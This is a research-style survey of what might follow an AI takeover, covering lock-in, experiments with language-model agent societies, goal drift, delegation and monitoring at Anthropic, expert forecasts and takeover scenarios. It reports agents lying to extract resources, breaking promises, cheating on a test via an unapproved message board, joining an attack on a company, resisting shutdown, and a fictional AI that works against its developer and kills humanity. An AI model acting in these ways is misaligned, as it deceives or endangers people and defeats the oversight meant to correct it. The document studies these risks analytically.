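The founders might lock in their mistakes. A government with this technology in 1800 might have made slavery permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore prefer institutions that are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. If votes were binding on the machines, people could still overrule them, so AI would not have taken over. After a takeover, the nearest equivalent is an AI with a fixed goal of doing what people would want if they were well informed. It could stop using a pollutant, or start treating a neglected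 group fairly, without changing that goal. Protection against the founders' mistakes would then depend on how well the AI judged what people would want.

Reflection might even make the values institutions start with less important. If moral questions have right answers that any careful thinker would reach, institutions that kept reflecting might arrive at similar values from very different beginnings, and only those that refused to reflect would keep their original values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention this possibility but don't rely on it. Growiec and Prettner's premise that any level of intelligence can serve any goal counts against it.

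A simple example shows how much lock-in can help or harm people. Suppose an AI government treats people either well or badly, and each century there is a 10% chance that it switches from one to the other. While it treats them badly, there is also a 10% chance per century that they die out, and they face no other dangers.

| How people are treated at the start | Expected survival if goals can change | Expected survival if goals are locked in |
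|---|---|---|
| well | 3,000 years | no limit |
| badly | 2,000 years | 1,000 years |

If the values in charge can change, badly treated people might be rescued, but well-treated people might lose their good treatment. Extinction is permanent, so in this example humanity eventually dies out unless good treatment is locked in. The argument for lock-in concerns whether the last column is achievable. Which row people would end up in depends on the goals the machines had when they took over. Because the argument works for almost any goal, it can't be used to predict which goal that would be.

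## What present AI systems show

The arguments about lock-in don't establish which goals machines would have when they took over. Experiments with today's AI systems offer some evidence on this, and on whether machines keep the goals people give them, trade with one another or help those who run short of resources. The agents in these experiments are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of human writing, connected to tools that let them act. They are much weaker than the machines in the growth models, run for hours or months, and depend on people for electricity and computers. An experiment can therefore show that a mechanism from one of the economic models occurs in practice, but not where it would lead after a century.

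### Agents that have to earn their energy

In Korinek's framework, machines work and consume much as people do. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether AI agents would develop economic relations without being told to. They set up 24 small worlds, each with six agents and lasting 25 days. Half used OpenAI's GPT models and half used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day to keep running and 0.08 per call to its language model, and stopped for good when it reached zero. It could earn more only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, three of which appeared each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could talk, vote for a leader and give energy away. Most were told to survive, but none were given instructions about trade, fairness or keeping promises.

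In the 12 main worlds, which had puzzles, the agents made 86 transfers to one another. Of these, 34 went to agents that could not otherwise have covered the next day's charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient survived it. In a separate world without puzzles, the agents held elections and managed a public energy supply but never gave one another anything.

In half of the main worlds, the elected leader decided who worked on the puzzles, and in the other half a random draw did. Leaders with this power gave themselves more of the work, and energy became more unequal. But the puzzles also went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest time any agent went without work was a day and a half shorter.

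The agents were bad at supporting themselves. The puzzles offered 70 units of energy a day, and six agents needed only about 29. By a rough calculation from the study's totals, the agents in the main worlds earned about a quarter of the energy they used, and the average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days. They lived mostly on the energy they started with. The experimenters also acted as human customers, because they gave energy for answers that no agent had any use for. These agents did not produce for other machines, though Korinek may be right that machines could.

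In four other worlds, energy no longer mattered, and an agent with none carried on as before. Compared with matched worlds where energy was vital, transfers fell from 41 to one, which is unsurprising when nobody needs rescuing. The agents nevertheless kept competing for the puzzles. They held 89 contested elections, and candidates made 36 promises of work. (Elsewhere in its account of such promises, the study describes a candidate who won and then gave the puzzles to others. "I made you a promise and I broke it," it told the agent it had let down.)

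This counts a little against the hope that machines will stop competing once they have plenty. However, the models were trained on a lot of text about human elections and may have been imitating them. The results also varied by model, with nearly all of the fall in transfers coming from the two GPT worlds and all of the increase in promises coming from the two DeepSeek worlds.

### Five towns and how they ended

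In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran more models through a richer simulation. They work for Emergence AI, a startup that sells to businesses, according to *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026). Ten agents live for 15 days in a town with a library, a police station and a town hall, and they can read real news and weather reports. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents have tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings down. Agents die if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them. They can change the rules or create new agents with 70% of the vote.

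Five towns started out the same except for the models that ran the agents.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | rose throughout | moderately active |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within four days | 180 | few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | very few | no votes |
| a mixture of all four | 3 | 237 | most votes, closely divided |

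The Grok total comes from Angelo. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke a rule, but they did not coordinate. They never voted, so they must have died from lack of energy, which shows that an AI society can fail without malice. Everyone in the Gemini town survived despite constant fights and arson, so an AI society can also last without order.

Agents in the Claude town committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies of any town, which the crime figures did not capture. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, while the ledger showed that it still had some.

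In the mixed town, Grok agents committed crimes in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the town where they lived only with copies of themselves. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the other agents around it. If so, testing a system alone would not be enough to predict how it would behave in a world run jointly by several systems. The Grok figures are some evidence for that conclusion, but they come from three agents in one town. The claim that Claude agents became worse in the mixed town rests on three crimes in more than 8,000 actions, which is too few to establish anything. Agents running the same model also behaved differently from one another. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, while the third committed three.

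None of the towns gained a new agent. The mixed town approved a proposal for one called Lux, and two agents published a letter of welcome, but Lux never appeared. In the models of competition, machines multiply whenever they have the resources, but the agents in these towns made little effort to do so. This is weak evidence against those models, because no agent could copy itself without a vote, and selection can operate even if only a few agents copy themselves freely.

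Akkil and colleagues report one run per town, though they say repeated runs ended in broadly the same way. They also used cheap models, and the companies' best models might behave differently. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes an agent society that opened to the public in August 2025 and ran for months, but its human users create and instruct the agents, so it is less informative about machines that govern themselves.

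### When there is not enough for everyone

After a takeover, people might depend on how AI systems divide scarce resources. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave groups of five AI agents a shared fishery for 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, so the group needs 35. The fishery can supply 50 a round in the easy version, but in the hardest it ends up supplying 28, exactly enough for four agents. The agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under them. A law can limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member.

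Rehm ran each version 40 times, with eight models. In the easy version, 52.5% of groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving when agents could not make laws, compared with 75% when they could. This difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the hardest version, no groups lasted all 12 rounds without a starvation when agents could not make laws, and one in 40 did when they could.

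Expelling one agent early could have saved the other four, and the agents often proposed it. But when the preview of a law named the agent to be expelled, the law passed only 1.6% of the time. Rehm then put slightly different versions of one law to many voters. Approval was 8% when the preview named the agent to be expelled and 55% when the law postponed the expulsion until a future crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, although most of them could describe the expulsion in their own words.

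People who lost out in a machine economy would mostly resemble the unnamed victim. When a decision raises the price of land or releases a slow pollutant, the people it will harm can't yet be identified. A system that would refuse to starve a named person might still approve a policy that later caused someone to starve. This is an extrapolation, because the agents in the fishery were voting about equals who could also vote.

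The agents were kinder when they had plenty. When Rehm gave each group a reserve of 100 units, the agents almost stopped proposing expulsions, and 11 of the 40 groups survived, ten of them with all five members. The shortage never exceeds 7 units a round, or 84 over the whole game, so the reserve could have covered it. The other 29 groups failed because they overfished or did not share the reserve in time. One reason for hope in earlier sections was that generosity requires little sacrifice in a rich economy. Abundance helped here, but the agents also had to be competent.

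### Keeping an assigned goal

An AI system could also stop pursuing the goal that people gave it. Arike and colleagues (2025) measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment firm. Every agent they tested drifted to some degree, especially over long runs in which other pressures conflicted with the goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. An agent managed a hedge fund under orders to maximise profit, while news reports and messages from colleagues urged it to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal, but newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba hardly did.

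After GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its assigned goal, Menon and colleagues had newer models take over the fund. Given its record, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 moved further from the goal. Some others identified the right goal but failed to pursue it properly. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so across all the variations. A model that keeps to its goal on its own can therefore lose it by reading the record of a predecessor that drifted. This would matter to an institution that tried to lock in its values, because its new systems would presumably consult the old ones' records. Fresh copies of the original system would be a better check if they judged a case without seeing those records.

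Agents can also fail by keeping a goal after their instructions change. In another test, experimenters had an agent seek profit for 15 steps and then told it to cut emissions instead. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, although Claude usually switched when it reasoned at length first. Hadfield and Koh also cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to shut them down.

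Drift is hard to tell from good judgement. In a hospital version of the test, the agent is told to put insured patients first, and critically ill patients may die while they wait. An agent that began treating the sickest first would score badly for drift, though many people would prefer that behaviour.

These runs involve a few dozen decisions, and the models do not change during a run. They provide little evidence about whether a goal would survive if a system redesigned itself, which is where the theory of stable values is least certain.

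### Whether models have stable preferences

The growth models assume a decision-maker that maximises something. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models increasingly resemble such a decision-maker. The study has models choose between pairs of outcomes and tests whether their choices are consistent. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. Larger models choose more consistently, with fewer such cycles. A utility function also predicts their choices more accurately, by giving each outcome a score and assuming the model will choose the higher-scoring one.

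Hadfield and Koh think the evidence is insufficient, citing work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that disputes whether language models have stable preferences that people can steer. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) still calls the question open, though it leans towards the view of Mazeika and colleagues.

Both sides could be partly right. A model might rank a hundred outcomes consistently when a researcher asks in one way, and rank them differently but just as consistently when asked in another. From the first test, the researcher would find a coherent utility function, but that function would not predict what the model did in a new setting. In an extreme example from Rehm's fishery, the share of agents that would vote for their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on one added sentence. Some of that variation is reasonable, since a sentence about duty to the community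 gives an agent a new reason. It is harder to defend the effect of postponing an expulsion that the agent knows will happen.

If preferences become more coherent as AI models improve, Growiec and Prettner's assumption of a single AI with a fixed objective becomes more realistic. If the models' preferences still depend on how a choice is worded, how AIs treat people after a takeover could depend on how one AI describes a choice to another.

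### Cooperation without instructions

Agents can also cooperate on a large scale without being asked to. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately used an unapproved message board in July 2026 to help one another cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators' report, describes the attack as a coordinated effort over several days.

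This makes it more plausible that many copies of an AI could act almost as one, as Growiec and Prettner assume when they model a single AI. Cooperation was easy for these agents because they came from one developer and had the same goal. The incident doesn't show whether systems with conflicting goals would cooperate, or whether any AI systems would work together to hold power for long.

### How much people have delegated

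The most detailed figures on delegation come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, "leads" is the level below full autonomy, at which Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at this level or the one below, where people and AI collaborate, and none is fully autonomous.

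Anthropic rated itself, using internal records such as staff messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that letting AI evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders may soon be able to check the rating, because Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators much the same access as its employees have, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

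The 26% figure shows how quickly people hand over work once a machine can do it. Even if the rating is accurate, the figure doesn't measure the share of Anthropic's decisions that Claude makes. Claude makes many small choices while doing the work, but a person gives the instruction and can stop the task.

The volume of work already makes close supervision difficult. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Checking each decision for ten seconds would take about 17,000 full-time staff, so software checks them instead. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, and a second program flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. Staff also supervise the tasks they assign, so people see more than those 50 cases. But they depend on AI to identify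 what needs their attention, much like the reviewers in the earlier example who paused a fast-growing economy for a month each year.

Anthropic has also run into a bottleneck of the kind Growiec and Prettner describe. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code and that human review now limits the pace. Suppose writing once took 70% of the time and review 30%. Even if Claude wrote everything instantly, the whole process could be only about 3.3 times faster. The company could hire more reviewers, accept the delay or let AI do more of the reviewing. A competitor that let AI do more of the reviewing would move ahead.

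Other firms also delegate a good deal. Nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude are automated, meaning the firm hands over a task instead of working through it with the model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) put the figure for Claude use in general at 43% in early 2025. The two figures cover different users, so the gap between them does not measure growth. Much of the business use is coding and office administration, and delegating these tasks does not mean letting Claude make business decisions, such as what to sell. Anthropic (2026) now also measures how much autonomy users give Claude, but the measure relies on Claude's own answers about anonymised transcripts.

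### Personal judgement

People also hand over decisions unrelated to their employer. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs, or in which people left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. Another Claude model rated the transcripts, and in a test its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

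Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, such as Claude confirming a delusion or making up facts, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018%, that they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell Claude.

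Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. They became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, though the mix of users may have changed. Users also rated conversations with such cases more highly than average. A company that trained its models to please users could therefore unintentionally encourage people to defer to AI.

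Two of the study's four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The ratings support one of that paper's claims, that people may give up influence willingly. But the study examined each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether someone who lets Claude write to their partner would also let it decide how they vote.

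## Expert forecasts and scenarios

Many people have estimated how likely an AI takeover is, but few have estimated what would follow one. In September 2026, for example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). His forecast doesn't indicate whether people would survive or how any survivors would live.

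### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question about danger is how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

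A quarter of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. Only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

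Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment from any advance in AI, and others only about cases where humans could not control the AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. The main question's median rose by no more than this five-point gap between 2023 and 2024. Wording also affects forecasts of timing. In the latest round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

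### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

Even a perfectly reliable answer to the main question would say little about life after a takeover, because extinction and disempowerment count equally. Three imaginary researchers could all answer 10%:

| Researcher | Chance of a takeover | Extinction | Severe disempowerment | People do well | Survival, given a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
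| A | 10% | 9% | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 1% | 9% | 0% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 90% |

A thinks a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. B thinks people would live on without power, and C thinks most takeovers would go well. The word "severe" is also open to interpretation, so someone who expects people to be rich but powerless under AI could reasonably answer 0% or 50%, depending on how bad they think powerlessness is.

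In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano put a 46% chance on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, a 22% chance on an AI takeover, and an 11% chance on a takeover that kills most people. Growiec and Prettner list his p(doom) as about 50%. Reading that as the chance of an AI takeover killing most people would overstate his estimate more than fourfold.

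Growiec and Prettner's scenario tree would separate some of these questions, but they know of no expert estimates of its four probabilities. Their table of illustrative values includes well-known names, but they matched the values roughly to each person's published p(doom) and warn readers not to attribute them to the people named. The rows for Elon Musk and for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, both imply a 19% chance of doom given a takeover, although their overall p(doom) figures are 15% and 0.38%. Because the values are illustrative, the matching 19% is not evidence that Musk and the superforecasters agree about AI rule.

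### Forecasting panels and tournaments

Most forecasts that separate death from disempowerment estimate only the risk of death. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This definition excludes a takeover that kills nobody but includes a terrorist's engineered virus that kills that many people, if AI helped to cause it.

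In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts were asked directly about extinction, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at about 3%. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from any cause at 5%, with AI contributing about three of the five percentage points. Metaculus forecasters have little reason to predict extinction, since they could not receive points for being right.

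In 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that after eight weeks of reading and debate, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. A catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. This definition excludes a future in which machines rule a booming economy and keep two million people confined.

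The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", which is close to asking when a takeover will happen. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who gives an even chance of displacement by 2045 but only a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 must think that humanity would probably survive the first decades of AI rule. If catastrophe can happen only after displacement, the chance of catastrophe given displacement is at most 40% for this person. This inference is rough, because the medians for displacement and catastrophe may come from different people, and some respondents may have counted as displacement a world where humans still had the last word but always took the advice of faithful AI systems.

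Much of the dispute was about timing, since the two groups' forecasts were closer for the more distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

Nobody has been able to check a forecast about life after an AI takeover against real outcomes. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and it's unclear how much of that skill carries over. Better evidence will not arrive soon. Answering one of the most informative near-term questions the two groups found, about what AI systems could do by 2030, would close only about 5% of the gap between them. The forecasts show that many informed people take the danger seriously, which is a good reason to prepare for it, but they don't measure how dangerous AI rule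 would be.

### Would the machines spare people?

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives one of the few direct estimates of what happens to people after a takeover. In it, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI seizes power, about half of all living people will die, and that there is a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He calls the notes speculative and low-effort. They do not cover a handover to aligned AI, where the outlook should be better.

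Greenblatt thinks that machines with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. They might, for example, boil the oceans or use up the living world for energy and materials. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay the machines' expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space, so even slight concern for people could be enough to save them. An AI might have picked up such concern in training, or other powerful beings, such as aliens it met later, might reward it for keeping people alive.

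Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least slight motivation of this kind, and a 20% chance that slight motivation would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient, be racing against other AIs, or never act on such a small priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that the AI has slight motivation and that it is enough. He also allows a 30% chance of much stronger motivation, and some chance that the AI does not want fast growth. After these adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. He adds about 4% for an AI that actively wants people dead or changed beyond recognition, and 5% for deaths in the takeover itself, since a weak AI might need to kill people to win.

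Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the goals developers specify in training won't remain the goals that matter once a system can rewrite itself, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would be unwise to leave people alive because they could build a rival AI. This is a strong reason for an AI to kill people while its hold on power is weak, but a weaker one once it controls every chip factory and can stop people from building anything dangerous.

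Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that a superintelligent AI would probably spare people because doing so would take so few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he writes that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77, but its owner won't give $77 to everyone who asks. Many rich people give away far more than that to causes they care about, so the argument depends on whether the AI would care about people at all.

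A reader of Greenblatt's notes thinks an AI that took over would almost certainly not care about people, and puts the chance of even slight motivation at 10–15%. The reader argues that if developers had made an AI care about actual people, it probably would not have taken over. Training that partly failed would more likely produce an AI that fills computers with crude simulations of people praising it. Using 10–15% instead of 85% lowers the chance that slight motivation exists and is sufficient from about 70% to about 10%. The argument that a caring AI probably would not have taken over is a good one, but it is less convincing for an AI with several goals, which might care somewhat about people and still want power for other reasons.

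An AI's slight concern for people might also be too weak to save them. In another of the reader's examples, an AI loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, which it could make up with eight million stars. But a billionth of the reachable universe is at least a galaxy, with around 100 billion stars. If sparing people meant giving up that much, this AI would kill them. It would spare them only if it had to give up about 12,500 times less. An AI that valued each extra star less than the one before would be more willing to spare people, for the same reason that the paperclip AI with a small concern for people shared some of its output.

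Christiano's 2023 figures imply about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people. He and Greenblatt therefore roughly agree about deaths, but they share many assumptions and have long worked in the same field, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

### Could a future run by AI be good in itself?

Growiec and Prettner count only human welfare, but a future terrible for people might still have some value if machines had good lives. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano asks when people should be glad to see AI flourish on its own terms. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. He guessed that the value of unaligned AI might make up for a quarter of what would be lost by building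 it, though he thought further reflection could move this estimate to zero or above 90%.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson describes AIs as humanity's descendants, because people make them and train them on human culture. Earlier generations could not control what their descendants valued, and many would have disliked the modern world, but Hanson doesn't think they should have prevented it. He sees much of the fear of AI as a fear of change that would happen without AI, only more slowly.

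Christiano replies to this sort of argument that AI may resemble a company more than a child. It is as easy to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit as it is to picture machines making strange art there. He also warns that people may sympathise with AI for bad reasons, since a system could learn to win sympathy without deserving it.

Other critics doubt that anyone would be there to enjoy such a future. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines a highly advanced economy without a single conscious being in it, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that even conscious machines could waste the universe if they lacked one important human trait. For example, minds with nearly all human values but no capacity for boredom might repeat the same perfect experience forever.

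Current language models learn from human writing, which makes completely alien goals somewhat less likely than they seemed in 2009. But a system that writes about joy may feel nothing, and researchers have no accepted test for whether it feels anything. Hanson's comparison also leaves out how the change happens. Children usually replace their parents without killing them, so someone could welcome AI descendants and still strongly object to being killed by them.

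### Rule by a few people instead

Even if people prevent an AI takeover, they could still lose control to other people. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel estimated that if AI progressed rapidly, two of today's eight largest democracies would have roughly a 25% chance of both becoming authoritarian by 2040. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and two colleagues describe how a leader might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him, or how a developer might hide such loyalties in systems that the government later uses.

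Davidson argues in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover by humans could plausibly be worse than one by AI, because people often fall short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are more patient and honest than most people. Davidson adds that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, but developers can try to avoid rewarding these traits in AI systems and can monitor how the systems behave.

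The main objection is that an AI that seizes power is unlikely to be an average one, because its training has probably gone badly wrong. A person who seizes a country is unlikely to be average either, but Davidson accepts that the objection counts more heavily against AI. Human rule also looks safer for human survival. A dictator needs air and food, and probably wants relatives, admirers or at least subjects, so he has reasons to keep some people alive that a machine may lack, though he might treat them terribly. Someone who cares most about avoiding extinction may therefore prefer the dictator, while someone who most fears lasting cruelty may prefer to take a chance on the AI.

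### Where detailed scenarios stop

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known step-by-step scenario of an AI takeover. In it, an American company discovers that its most advanced AI, Agent-4, has been working against it. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether a small committee of officials and executives keeps using Agent-4.

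If it does, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own goals. People trust the successor because it is useful. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart while robots build a new economy. In 2030 the machines release engineered diseases that kill almost everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors. By 2035 the machines are spreading into space. They also keep human-like creatures that sit in offices and happily approve of everything, which satisfies some of the drives Agent-4 acquired in training. An AI could therefore care about something resembling human approval without sparing any humans.

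In the other ending, the company goes back to systems whose reasoning its staff can read and builds AI that obeys the committee. People become extremely rich, the United States and China agree on a treaty, and rockets leave to settle space. AI never takes over, and a small group of people is left with enormous power. The story does not cover what they or their successors do with it.

In the first ending, humans live under AI rule for only a couple of years, and the story covers just five years after their deaths. The team has since kept revising its dates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Such updates are about when AI becomes powerful enough to take over and add little about what it would do with that power.

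A detailed story can show that an outcome is possible and expose steps that an abstract argument skips, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely. A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has about an 11% chance of happening. The massacre in *AI 2027* also depends on an assumption about what Agent-4 wants. If the machines had cared slightly more about living people, they could have taken power in the same way and left humanity alive.

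Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society ruled by ems, which are software copies of particular human brains. Employers make vast numbers of copies of a few hundred highly productive people, wages fall to little more than the cost of running an em, and the economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living. Those who own shares or land become rich, and those who own nothing may starve unless somebody helps them. Hanson expects the ems to leave human property alone because their own property depends on the same laws, and he compares humans to retired people, whom workers rarely rob.

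Ems would find human law and loyalties familiar because they were once human, but other kinds of AI might not. Even with ems, the protection this gives humans would have to last through enormous change. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two of calendar time, but an em running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience each year as a thousand. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 17-million-fold in two years. Hanson says little about what would come next, so even his unusually thorough account leaves the fate of ordinary humans uncertain from about the third year.
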